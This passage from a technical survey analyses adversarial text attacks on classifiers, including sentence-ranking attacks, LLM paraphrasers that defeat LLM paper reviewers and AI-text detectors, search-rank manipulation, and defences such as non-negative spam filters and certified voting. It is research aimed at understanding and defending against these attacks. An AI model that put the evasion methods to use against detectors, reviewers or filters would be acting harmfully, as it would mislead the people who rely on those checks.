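| MR film reviews | 26.0% | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Questions sorted by type | 1.8% | 2.5% | 10.8% |
| Hate speech | 30.6% | 31.0% | 55.3% |
| First sentences of real and fake news | 29.9% | 48.9% | 57.0% |

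CLARE is an attack that uses a language model to replace, insert and merge words. R&R's advantage requires many queries, because it rewrites 50 copies of each text up to 200 times and may need 10,000 queries for the rewrites alone. It also picks spans at random, without first looking for the sentences that most influence the classification. This is practical for the texts in this test, whose average lengths range from 8 to 43 words, but a long document has many more irrelevant places to edit.

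Some successful edits are tiny. Changing "the impressive cast list" to "this impressive cast list" made BERT label a review as positive, even though the review called the film "pure junk".

### Language models as rewriters

Until recently, an attacker who wanted fluent rewrites guided by the classifier's output might have asked people to write them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers who edited reviews misled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 texts, compared with 38.2% for a genetic search.

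Language models can now do the rewriting. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) uses three of them to change a lie-detection classifier's verdict by paraphrasing statements. Each model gets up to ten attempts per statement and is given its earlier versions and the classifier's confidence in each. This search has no separate stage for sentences or words, because the choice of what to change is left to the model. For comparison, the models also rewrite statements once without feedback.

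*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models both as attackers and as classifiers of hateful, toxic, spam and fake texts. It also tests paraphrasing as a defence, in which GPT-4o rewrites the incoming text before it reaches the classifier. The rewording is meant to make the text's original character detectable again.

Rewording a small part of a long document can change how a model judges the whole. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) rewrites only the abstract of a scientific paper, without changing its meaning, and raises the score that a language model gives the whole paper. The effect appeared across several conferences and models. Paraphrasing the submission again before review partly undid it.

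Detectors of AI-written text are a special case because the correct label depends on who wrote the text, not on what it means. A machine's paraphrase of a machine's text therefore keeps its label even if the meaning shifts. In *StealthRL*, Ranganath and Ramesh (2026) found that after adversarial paraphrasing, these detectors caught only 2.4% of AI-written texts on average when set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written ones.

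### When a rank changes instead of a label

In a related attack on search engines, someone edits a document to move it up the results for a particular query. *SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) targets dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents closest to the query. The attacker sees only the top ten results and uses them to train a copy of the retriever. The attack then collects documents related to the query, picks five that represent different topics among them, and joins each to the target document. Finally, it replaces words with synonyms, guided by the copy's gradients.

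This table gives the share of target documents that reached the top ten:

| Original rank | Joined text only | Synonyms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 to 200 | 27.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| 201 to 1,000 | 15.8% | 32.8% | 51.9% |
| Below 1,000 | 4.5% | 15.6% | 34.9% |

For the lowest-ranked documents, the two steps together succeeded more often than the sum of their separate success rates. Additive evidence can produce this pattern, even though it looks like increasing returns. If a document needs 3 more points to reach the top ten and each step adds 2, it gets there only when both steps are used.

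In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) train language models to write sentences that raise a document's rank when inserted into it. They warn that rewriting too much can dilute the message the attacker wants people to find. An attacker on a search engine has to preserve that message rather than a true label.

### A part can change while the whole does not

An edit can reverse the meaning of one sentence without changing the label a reader would give the whole document. Lei, Cao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review which complains that the quality of the food "has really plummeted" and that the clam chowder is now watery and gross. CLARE changed "plummeted" to "soared", which reverses the sentence, but the complaint about the chowder remains, so a reader may well take the whole review as negative. PLAT wrote that the quality "has also somewhat plummeted",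 which keeps the sentence itself negative. Both edits made BERT label the review positive.

A check on the edited sentence would reject "soared", while a check on the whole review might accept it. Sentence-level checks can also miss a change in the review's overall sentiment. In the four-sentence film review, an attacker could change the acting from "superb" to "decent" and the photography from "beautiful" to "pleasant". Both sentences would still be favourable and pass their own checks, but a reader might now find that the complaints about the plot and the ending outweigh the praise. If readers also add up evidence, they too have a margin, and a valid attack must use up the classifier's margin without using up theirs.

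PLAT's filter checks only the sentence that contains the new phrase, so it can miss the gradual loss of a review's overall verdict. Similarity scores for a whole document can miss a reversed sentence, since one among many may hardly lower them. Label preservation in these attacks is defined for the whole document, but a real attacker may care more about one part. For example, a spammer gains nothing from an email that still reads as spam if the edited sentence no longer makes the offer.

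### What human readers say

Keeping the label is a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, had five workers label each of 5,581 examples and notes that stricter tests of meaning often give much lower rates. Lei, Cao and colleagues' raters judged that 77.1% of PLAT's edited Yelp reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49.8% for CLARE, but that fewer than 40% kept their original meaning under any attack tested.

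Synonym attacks do poorly at preserving meaning too. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), workers rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that a replacement preserved the meaning. They tended to disagree for every attack, whether they saw the two words alone or in context. A language model that proposes words to fit the context doesn't solve this, since "good" and "bad" fit equally well into "the food was ___".

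In the largest of these reader surveys, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 people gave the correct label to 88.8% of the original texts and 71.9% of the attacked ones. Five of the nine attacks misled readers more than a quarter of the time. For the other four, readers labelled over 80% of the texts correctly, which was not significantly different from their accuracy on the originals.

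Longer texts seem more likely to keep their original labels after an attack. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), readers' accuracy on IMDB reviews was only 2% lower after the attack. Most of a long review is left unedited and still expresses the reviewer's opinion. But short texts can keep their labels too, since TextDecepter's raters gave the original label to more than 90% of its edited one-sentence reviews.

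An attack's success rate is a poor guide to whether the rewritten text keeps its original label. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained a network to rewrite short Yelp reviews and tuned each version of it so that the classifier's accuracy was always about 75%. One version preserved the original sentiment in only 12% of the human judgements, and 80% were undecided. The share judged to preserve the sentiment rose to 46% when the researchers trained the network to aim for only moderate confidence in the wrong label, because this rewarded it less for reversing the sentiment outright. The share reached 68% when they also used word vectors that separate opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey", and let the network copy all but the most important words from the original.

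Stricter checks make attacks fail more often. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints until human judges found that its edits preserved meaning better and were harder to notice. Its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. But part of such a drop may be due to a weak search method, because R&R still succeeded on 63.4% of the MR reviews at a similarity threshold where TextFooler succeeded on 26.0%.

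Some invalid edits still passed that threshold. Readers' average agreement with the original labels of R&R's texts was 85% for MR, and ranged from 76% for hate speech to 99% for AG news items. If the rated texts were typical, R&R produced a valid adversarial example for about 54% of the MR reviews that BERT had labelled correctly.

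## Do text classifiers really add up the evidence of their sentences?

Some classifiers, such as naive Bayes, add up evidence by design. For the neural classifiers that most attacks target, treating evidence as additive is an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the classifier, the size of the text segments and the kind of edit.

Saxena states the assumption in a sentence, but TextDecepter relies on four separate claims:

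1. The label that a sentence gets on its own shows which class it supports in the document.
2. The document's score is the sum of its sentences' evidence, with no constant added.
3. A sentence contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it and wherever it stands.
4. There are only two classes, so evidence against one is evidence for the other.

Even a perfectly additive classifier can have a constant or a third class, and either is enough to mislead the attack.

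### A constant can reverse a sentence's label

A negative constant can make sentences that each look negative add up to a positive text, as in the earlier example of set B. With a constant b of −1 and three sentences that each carry evidence of +0.5 for "positive", any one of them scores −0.5, but all three together score +0.5. The constant enters the score once per test text, so three separate tests include it three times and the joined text only once. If sᵢ = b + eᵢ is the score of sentence i alone, then k joined sentences score

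s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ − (k − 1)b,

which here is −1.5 + 2 = +0.5.

This breaks TextDecepter's ranking. If these three sentences make up set B, the sentences assumed to count against a positive review's label, then B is itself classified as positive. It stays positive whichever supporting sentence the attacker adds, so every supporting sentence reaches level 1. This B also raises each aggregate's score by 1.5, when it was meant to lower the score and make the aggregate easier to flip than the sentence alone. A synonym too weak to change the sentence's label therefore can't change the aggregate's either.

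A constant of +1 does less harm. A complaint with evidence of −0.5 would score +0.5 on its own, so the attacker would mistake it for praise and waste edits on it. But the sentences left in B would still get the opposite label when joined, because the formula subtracts a positive number.

The constant is the score of a text that contains no evidence. In naive Bayes, it is the prior. It decides the label of a sentence such as "I saw it on a Tuesday". For *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (Angelidis and Lapata, 2017), annotators labeled every sentence in 197 reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral sentences were about equally common in reviews of every rating. A two-class classifier has no neutral label, so the sign of the constant determines whether TextDecepter counts all these sentences as supporters or all as opponents.

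An attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate the constant by scoring an empty text, then subtract it. In a hard-label attack, the same query reveals only the constant's sign.

### A third class

Now take a news classifier that adds up evidence separately for each topic and returns the topic with the highest total:

| Text | Politics | Business | Sport | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms will pay the new tax. | 2 | 3 | 0 | business |
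| Two players refused to meet the minister. | 2 | 0 | 3 | sport |
| Both sentences | 4 | 3 | 3 | politics |

The classifier labels the two sentences "politics" together, but neither one alone. TextBugger would discard both, leaving nothing to edit, and TextDecepter would count both as evidence against the label they jointly produce. Deleting each sentence in turn would correctly show that both matter, since removing either one changes the label.

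With two classes, all sentences that oppose one class push the score toward the other. If the classes are politics, business and sport, a sentence about business and a sentence about sport both oppose politics but support different classes. Saxena tested only two-class sentiment and left other tasks to future work.

### Sentences that change one another

In many cases, a sentence's contribution depends on its neighbours. "The critics call it a masterpiece" sounds like praise unless the next sentence is "They are wrong". "What a triumph" is ironic after "The projector broke and everyone cheered". "However" can turn everything before it into a concession. Order also matters, since "It has flaws. I loved it" is a warmer verdict than "I loved it. It has flaws."

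A single sentence can also contain contrasting opinions. Angelidis and Lapata give the example "I didn't enjoy most of them, but the burger was brilliant", which has no clear sentiment as a whole, though each of its clauses does. They therefore also split reviews into clauses.

A surprising verdict is a counterexample to additivity only if the same sentence contributes different amounts depending on the sentences around it. One restaurant review in the paper praises the burger, the milkshake and the food in general, complains about a horrible drive-through and a half-hour wait, and gives two stars out of five. Counting opinions would make the review favourable, but summing their weights would not if the complaints outweigh the praise. Likewise, a closing "Don't bother" after a page of praise may just be one sentence with very strong evidence.

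A score-based attacker can test this for two sentences with four queries. The interaction between them is

f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither),

where f is the classifier's score and everything else in the text stays fixed. In the additive model the result is always zero, whatever the constant. Suppose the sentence about the critics scores +2 alone, "They are wrong" scores −0.5, the pair scores −2 and an empty text scores 0. The interaction is −2 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.5, so the pair is far more negative than the separate scores imply.

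The score must be on the log-odds scale, because confidence cannot rise above 1. If two sentences each have evidence of +3 and there is no constant, confidence is 0.95 with either sentence alone and 0.998 with both. The second sentence adds as much evidence as the first but barely raises confidence.

A classifier may also miss an interaction between words that any reader would notice, which makes it more additive than the language itself. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reproduces a case where an LSTM mislabels a sentence because it misses how "never" and "fails" combine. By contrast, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that a smaller version of BERT correctly classified "Her acting never fails to impress" as positive, and that hiding "never" turned its score negative. Examples of how words interact in language therefore can't establish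 how a particular classifier behaves.

### Sentences and fragments in isolation

Angelidis and Lapata's own classifier gives some support for judging each sentence on its own. It predicts the sentiment of each segment from that segment's words, then averages these predictions with weights that depend on the surrounding segments. They trained it only on whole reviews and their ratings. Given single sentences that people had labelled positive or negative, it correctly classified 94.0% of those from Yelp and 91.9% of those from IMDB.

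Neutral sentences were harder to classify. Angelidis and Lapata measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most members of a class and raises few false alarms. The score for neutral Yelp sentences was 39.6 out of 100, or 44.6 when they also used the weights to discount unimportant segments.

On IMDB sentences, the network's average F1 score over the three classes was 45.7 when every segment had equal weight and 60.0 when the network learned the weights. This counts against treating all sentences alike, but the network could still be adding up their evidence, because a sum can give some sentences more weight than others.

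In a two-class version of this network, TextDecepter's inference about B would always be correct, even though the weights depend on context and the attack's assumption is false. If every sentence in B has a confidence in "positive" below one half, any weighted average of those confidences is also below one half.

Most target classifiers are not built to add up the evidence of their sentences, and the labels they give fragments can mean very little. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's answer stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained. A reading-comprehension model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with confidence 0.78, and gave the same answer with confidence 0.91 when the question was reduced to "did".

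People often could not classify the reduced inputs correctly. On one of the tasks, they judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs in which it follows, human accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% after the reduction, while the model's answers stayed the same by design. Feng and colleagues attribute the model's behavior to overconfidence, since nothing in training teaches a model to be unsure about meaningless input. A confident label for an isolated sentence may therefore reflect how the model handles short texts rather than the sentence's role in a review. The problem is probably milder for sentence-level attacks, though, because a full sentence is closer to normal input than a single word is.

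The same experiments contradict the claim that a part's contribution is fixed. In a question about a company that won free advertising, removing one other word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

### How well a sum fits

Several methods are meant to separate what each part of a text contributes from how the parts interact. *Beyond Word Importance* (2018) proposes contextual decomposition, which splits an LSTM's internal state into the contribution of a chosen phrase and everything else. According to *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020), the split is only approximate because the contributions combine nonlinearly. That paper uses the error to measure how strongly words depend on one another.

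*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) averages the four-query formula over different contexts. Its method, HEDGE, repeatedly splits a text where the two sides interact least. In the negative review "a waste of good performance", LIME picks out "waste", but HEDGE rates "waste of good" as most important, so the strongest unfavourable phrase contains a favourable word.

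Chen and colleagues then deleted the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. On short film-review texts, deleting HEDGE's top-ranked words lowered BERT's confidence by 0.479 on average, compared with 0.464 for words ranked by one-at-a-time deletion. HEDGE scores a word by the classifier's output for that word alone, so this result supports testing parts in isolation, as TextBugger does, but provides little evidence about interactions.

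LIME's results on long IMDB reviews are more informative because LIME fits an additive model. Against an LSTM, the words it selected lowered confidence by 0.764, compared with 0.630 for one-at-a-time deletion. Against BERT, they lowered it by only 0.060, compared with 0.335. BERT may be less additive than the LSTM, or LIME may have needed more queries to fit BERT.

Kang and colleagues measured the fit of a sum directly. They hid random selections of a text's parts, recorded the model's score each time, and fitted three kinds of model to the results: a constant plus one term per part, the same with a term for every pair, and SPEX, which searches for the most important combinations of any size. They tested each on 10,000 new random selections per text. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the score that a model reproduces:

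| Texts and parts | Number of parts | Sum | Sum with pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, by word | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, by word | 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Film reviews, by word | 128–255 | 0.63 | not feasible | 0.82 |
| Film reviews, by word | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |
| Encyclopedia articles, by sentence | 8–15 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
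| Encyclopedia articles, by sentence | 32–63 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Encyclopedia articles, by sentence | 64–127 | 0.53 | not feasible | 0.63 |

For the film reviews, a sum reproduces more than half of the variation at every length. Where Kang and colleagues could add pairs to the sum, the pairs closed most of its gap to SPEX. The sum does much worse on sentences, but that test is close to a worst case because a language model had to answer questions that require facts from several sentences. The score was the probability the model gave to its original answer. In one text of 128 sentences, SPEX correctly identified the three sentences needed for the answer as the strongest three-way combination.

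Neither test covers how a sentiment classifier combines the sentences of a review, which is what hierarchical attacks depend on. A sum over sentences might fit better there than a sum over words, because word pairs such as "never fails" lie within one sentence, so their combined effect is part of that sentence's evidence. Random hiding also removes about half of the text, and what remains is much stranger than a review with a few words replaced by synonyms.

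*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) matched the fit of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries. Its interaction model fitted 15% to 25% better than an additive model, which stopped improving as the number of queries grew. Deleting the parts that the interaction model ranked highest changed the output over 20% more than deleting those that the additive model ranked highest, so an attacker who ignores interactions picks worse targets.

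They also found that a large combination rarely matters unless the smaller combinations within it matter too. When they took a strong combination and left out one part, the rest was also among the strongest combinations more than 80% of the time. This helps an attacker who tests parts one at a time, since a sentence that matters in combination will usually have some effect of its own. But that effect is an average over many versions of the text, so deleting the sentence from the full document may still change nothing, as with the comment that contains two abusive sentences.

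An attacker could also model interactions, but the number of queries needed depends on the size of the parts. SPEX used about 35,000 queries for a 300-word review. With sentences as the parts, a 12-sentence review has only 12 single terms and 66 pairs, which an attacker could estimate with a few hundred queries.

### Why length matters

Part of the misfit comes from how transformers combine words. Attention, their central operation, takes a weighted average of the words' vectors. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, use this to prove that a one-layer transformer cannot represent a constant plus a fixed contribution from each word, except in trivial cases such as a classifier whose output never changes. If a text consists of one word repeated, the average, and therefore the output, is the same for one copy as for five. An additive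 model would have to move the score further with each copy.

The proof leaves out word order, but Leemann and colleagues report the same mismatch in practical models. They suggest giving each word two scores, one for its effect alone and one for its weight relative to other words. Angelidis and Lapata's network scores segments in much the same way.

The proof shows that no exact sum exists, but a sum could still be a close approximation. The proof also relies on comparing texts of different lengths, as attackers do when they delete a sentence or submit it alone. Replacing a word or paraphrasing a sentence changes the length much less, so a sum may predict the effect of these edits better.

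In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) tested how well a sum of separate effects predicts a language model's answers. One prompt was a story of 20 sentences, each with ten interchangeable paraphrases, followed by an unrelated question with two possible answers. Other prompts varied typos, metadata or the animals in a list. They measured the log odds of the two answers for 16 language models on 12,000 random versions of each prompt, then fitted the log odds as a constant plus one term for each choice made in the prompt. The median R² on new versions was about 0.75, and 90% of results were between 0.54 and 0.93.

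These conditions make a sum more likely to fit well. The story is irrelevant to the question, so its sentences are unlikely to qualify one another, whereas "They are wrong" in a review serves only to qualify what came before. The R² values also can't be compared directly with those from SPEX, because swapping paraphrases and hiding half the words produce different variation in the output.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) also finds that a sum works well for language models that choose between options with four attributes. Its main results hardly changed when the sum was replaced by a model that treats every combination of attributes separately. By contrast, *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) reports that a random forest, which can represent interactions, best reproduced the scores of an essay-grading transformer in every condition. But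 the study could not separate the role of interactions from that of nonlinear effects of single features, which a random forest can also capture.

### Guiding a search and defining success

TextDecepter's assumption about sentences is at best roughly true of the classifiers it attacked, but it still overturned between 49% and 81% of correct labels in Saxena's tests, depending on the classifier, the texts and how strictly it matched parts of speech. The attack can succeed anyway because the assumption only affects which edits it tries and keeps. It counts as successful only when the classifier gives the whole edited document a different label, and checking that label requires no assumption about sentences.

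Boix-Adsera and Tessler use their additive model to rank the possible versions of a prompt. They then test the 100 highest and 100 lowest on the language model and keep the most extreme measured results, so the ranking only has to place one good version in each group of 100. With a six-sentence story, paraphrasing alone moved one model's answer to a moral question from a 94% probability of "no" to a 99.93% probability of "yes".

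For each 18-word sentence that TextBugger wrongly ranks ahead of the decisive one, it makes up to 108 extra queries, 18 to rank the words and 90 to try five edits on each. It also makes needless changes, which can push the computed similarity below the limit and end the attack. If it discards the decisive sentence at the start, it may miss a solution that exists. A wrong ranking can't make it report that the label changed when it didn't, provided the classifier always assigns the same label to the same text. No ranking of sentences can show whether a reader would still give the document its original label.

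An attack's success rate is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is additive. HLBB succeeded more often than TextDecepter without assuming additivity, and Saxena's test without aggregates mainly showed that several edits work better than one. A direct test would compare each sentence's score alone, minus the classifier's constant term, with the drop in the document's score from deleting that sentence. In an additive classifier, the two numbers are equal.

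A defender who relies on the sum cannot use a final query to catch a mistake. Suppose a review has a margin of 1.5, and editing each of two sentences alone can lower the score by at most 1.0 and 0.4. If evidence is additive, attacking both sentences lowers the score by at most 1.4, so the defender can guarantee that the label won't change. But if the edits reinforce each other and together lower the score by 1.7, the label changes and the guarantee is false.

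## How can a classifier combine parts so that a few edits cannot decide the label?

A defender can limit the effect of a few edits by choosing the combining rule, which turns a classifier's judgements on parts of a text into one label. If the classifier judges each part separately and then applies a known rule, the defender no longer has to estimate how the parts interact. The rule determines how many parts an attacker must change to change the label.

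### Sum, "any" and vote

The four sentences in the film review discussed earlier have evidence of +3, +1, −1 and −1.5. A classifier that adds these values gets +1.5 and returns "positive". But one extreme part can outweigh all the others. Adding a single sentence with evidence of −2 lowers the total to −0.5 and changes the label to "negative".

Under the rule "positive if any part is positive", the praise for either the acting or the photography is enough to make the review positive, however much criticism the attacker adds. To change the label, the attacker has to turn both favourable sentences negative. In the earlier example, edits that a reader would accept could lower their scores by at most 1.0 and 0.8, to +2.0 and +0.2. The review therefore stays positive, although the same two edits changed its label under a sum.

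This rule gives no protection in the other direction. If every sentence of a review is critical, inserting "The popcorn was excellent" makes the whole review positive. The rule therefore suits tasks in which attackers want only one of the labels. Spammers want their mail to pass as legitimate, so a filter can use "spam if any part is spam". False alarms also accumulate under this rule. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, independently of one another, flags 11% of harmless emails with 12 segments.

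In a majority vote, every part counts equally, however strong its evidence. Suppose a classifier splits a document into seven fixed segments, and five vote "positive" and two "negative". Changing one vote leaves a majority of 4 to 3, but changing two reverses the result. In general, a majority of a to b survives changes to m segments if a − b is greater than 2m.

Each rule gives a hierarchical attacker a different reason to pick a part:

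| Combining rule | What turns a positive document negative | Where to edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A total drop larger than the margin | The parts whose evidence can fall furthest |
| Positive if any part is | Turning every positive part negative | All positive parts, including the strongest |
| Vote | Turning enough parts to reverse the majority | The positive parts closest to zero |

The guarantee for the vote holds only if an edit stays inside its segment. Suppose the classifier cuts a 280-word review into seven segments of 40 words. Inserting one word at the beginning pushes the last word of each segment into the next, so all seven segments change and an eighth appears. The votes may well stay the same, but the guarantee no longer applies because its proof covers only one changed segment.

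Splitting the text at the ends of sentences confines an inserted word to one segment. But an attacker can still add whole sentences, and four new critical sentences turn a 5 to 2 majority into a 5 to 6 loss. A classifier can instead group words by identity rather than position, so that an inserted word changes only the group it joins.

### Spam if any segment is spam

Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, built a filter on the "any" rule to stop good word attacks. The filter splits each email into segments and estimates a probability pⱼ that segment j is spam, using logistic regression. It then combines them as

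P(spam | email) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If the sales pitch has a probability of 0.90 and an added segment has 0.05, the email scores 0.905. Adding a segment can never lower the score, but ten harmless segments at 0.05 each together score 0.40.

Training adjusts the weights until the formula predicts the labels of whole emails as well as possible, so nobody has to label the segments. Researchers call this multiple-instance learning because each training example is a set of instances with a single label.

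Jorgensen and colleagues tried four ways of splitting an email:

- Split-half cuts the text in the middle.
- Split-term sorts the words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups, according to how often each word occurs in the two kinds of training email.
- Split-projection represents the email as a vector of word weights and projects it onto a typical spam vector and a typical legitimate one.
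- Split-subtraction subtracts each of two average vectors, one for spam and one for legitimate mail, from the email's vector.

They sorted 36,674 emails from the TREC 2006 collection by date into 11 groups, trained on each group and tested on the next. In the attack, they added up to 500 good words to half of the spam. They set each filter so that 90% of the messages it flagged were spam, then measured recall, the share of spam it caught:

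| Filter | Recall without attack | Recall with 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Split-term | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Split-half | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Split-projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Logistic regression on the whole email | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Split-subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Support vector machine, another linear filter | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Half of the spam was unaltered, so a recall near 50% means the filter may have missed almost every padded message. Only about a tenth of the added words were among the 500 words and other features that the filters used, but that was enough to lower recall this far.

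The "any" rule alone did not help. Split-subtraction did no better than ordinary logistic regression, and a multiple-instance filter that treated each email as one segment behaved almost exactly like logistic regression. Split-term worked because the added words went into the legitimate-looking group and left the spam-like group unchanged. They could still lower the legitimate-looking group's score, which may explain the small remaining loss.

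A filter needs legitimate-looking words to tell ordinary messages from spam, even though spammers can misuse them. When Jorgensen and colleagues discarded these words along with the neutral ones, padding had no effect on the filter, but the filter never caught more than 75.7% of the spam.

Like any split by position, split-half is vulnerable to where a spammer puts the good words. Recall began to fall substantially once the attack added more than 50 words, probably because a long block of good words reaches into both halves. Spreading the words out lowered recall further, from 67.3% to 50.6%, when the researchers inserted three good words before and after every six words of the spammer's pitch, up to the same total of 500. The other three splits ignore word order, so this arrangement did no additional damage to them.

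Even split-term failed against an attacker who knew the training data and the filter's vocabulary. When the attacker added every available good word to every spam message, split-term's recall fell to 74.3%, and only 77.2% of the messages it flagged were spam. Logistic regression caught 5.7% of the spam. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated by this attack.

### No credit for good words

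The multiple-instance rule is a sum in disguise. If sⱼ is the score of segment j before logistic regression converts it into a probability, then

−log P(legitimate | email) = log(1 + e^s₁) + … + log(1 + e^sₙ).

Every term is positive, so no segment can count in the email's favour. Fleshman and colleagues' non-negative filter applies the same principle to single words, none of which can have a negative weight.

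Legitimate-looking words still help set the threshold during training. After training they have a weight of zero, and an email without spam-like words counts as legitimate by default. The main drawback is therefore missed spam. On the 2006 emails, recall fell from 99.3% to 82.0% and accuracy fell to 82.6%, in a collection where labelling every email as spam would be 66% accurate. On the 2007 emails, recall fell from 99.9% to 94.0%.

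Fleshman and colleagues point out that these figures beat split-term's 74.3% under the attack that uses every good word. The two tests used different vocabularies and divided the emails differently, so the size of the difference means little. But of the two methods, only the non-negative filter is backed by a proof.

The principle also applies to neural networks if every layer has non-negative weights, because a negative weight in an early layer could let an added word lower a value that later layers use. Fleshman and colleagues tested this on MalConv, a network that detects malware from a program's raw bytes. Appending an unused section to malicious files got 95.4% of them past the original network and 0.6% past the non-negative version. The constraint lowered accuracy without an attack from 94.1% to 89.4%.

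The 0.6% should have been zero. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a padding symbol, and malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as a weak sign of malware. The appended bytes replaced some of that padding, and random bytes worked just as well. Adding text is harmless only if it displaces none of the existing input. A text classifier that reads only the first 300 words has the same weakness, since a spammer can put a long harmless passage at the top and push the pitch past the cutoff.

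Spammers can still remove or disguise their own words, but Fleshman and colleagues argue that this forces them to do more work. The non-negative rule doesn't suit sentiment analysis, where attackers may want to make a good review look bad or a bad one look good. For tasks with more than two classes, Fleshman and colleagues tried a version with a separate non-negative output for each class, but known attacks on images defeat it.

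### A vote over masked copies

Certified robustness is a proof that no edit within a stated limit can change the label of a given document. One way to get such a proof is to take a vote over random selections of words instead of fixed segments. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call their version RanMASK. It classifies a document of h words as follows:

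1. Choose k of the h words at random and replace all the others with a placeholder.
2. Classify the result with a model trained on texts masked in this way.
3. Repeat this many times and return the label with the most votes.

An altered word can affect only the copies that keep it. There are C(h, k) ways to choose k words from h, and C(h − r, k) of them avoid all r altered words. The share of copies that an attacker can affect is therefore

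Δ = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k).

If a document has 200 words and each copy keeps 10 of them, altering five words affects about 23% of the copies (Δ ≈ 0.23). In the worst case, all of the affected copies switch to another label. A label that had more than 0.50 + 0.23 = 0.73 of the votes would still have a majority, so an attacker cannot overturn it by changing any five words, whatever the replacements, including misspellings.

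Even when the vote is unanimous, this classifier can guarantee its label against at most thirteen altered words, because changing thirteen words affects just under half of the copies and changing fourteen affects more than half. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites one 18-word sentence. Keeping fewer words per copy raises the limit but gives the classifier less text to work with.

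There are too many possible copies to classify them all, so Zeng and colleagues use 1,000 random copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to calculate a 95% confidence lower bound on that label's share of the votes. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and it requires thousands of runs of the model per document.

They also loosen the condition. The label can lose votes only from affected copies that originally voted for it, so it can lose at most βΔ, where β is the share of affected copies that did. They estimate β by the label's overall share p, which lowers the threshold in the example from 0.73 to about 0.65. But that estimate is an average over random choices of words, so it may not hold for the words an attacker chooses.

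Suppose each copy keeps a tenth of the words, and the classifier labels as positive every copy that contains the word "love" and 53% of the rest. The positive share is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.53 = 0.577. The loosened condition certifies the review against one altered word, since 0.577 × 0.90 = 0.519, which is above one half. But if an attacker replaces "love" with a word that makes the classifier label every copy containing it as negative, the share falls to 0.477 and the label changes. The stricter condition, with β set to 1, correctly gives no guarantee. The two conditions give nearly the same result when almost all copies receive the same label.

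Zeng and colleagues tested the method on AG news items and on single sentences from film reviews (SST2). The table gives the number of altered words against which they report guarantees for at least half of the texts:

| Words masked | AG: accuracy | AG: guaranteed words | SST2: accuracy | SST2: guaranteed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
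| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

These counts appear to be one too high. With 40% of the words masked, each word stays visible in 60% of the copies, so changing it could overturn even a unanimous vote. The theorem therefore can't guarantee the label against even one changed word at that rate, but the table lists one. The error seems to come from the published pseudocode, which raises the number of words until the test fails and then returns the number that failed. The best result for news is therefore probably four words instead of five. *MaskPure* (2024), which builds on the same procedure, reports a guarantee of one word with only 10% of the words masked, which can't be right either.

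Voting also makes a classifier harder to attack in practice, partly because it hides small changes in the model's scores from the attacker. Under TextFooler, an unprotected model kept 15.8% accuracy on AG. RanMASK kept 42.7% when it averaged the model's scores over the copies and 55.1% when it counted votes. Zeng and colleagues explain that a greedy attack relies on small improvements, and replacing a single word often leaves the vote count unchanged.

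### Deleting words instead of masking them

RanMASK's proof covers only replaced words, so it does not hold if an attacker inserts even one word. A masked copy of a 201-word text has 201 positions, so it never matches a masked copy of the 200-word original. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) deletes words instead of masking them, so copies of the two texts can match.

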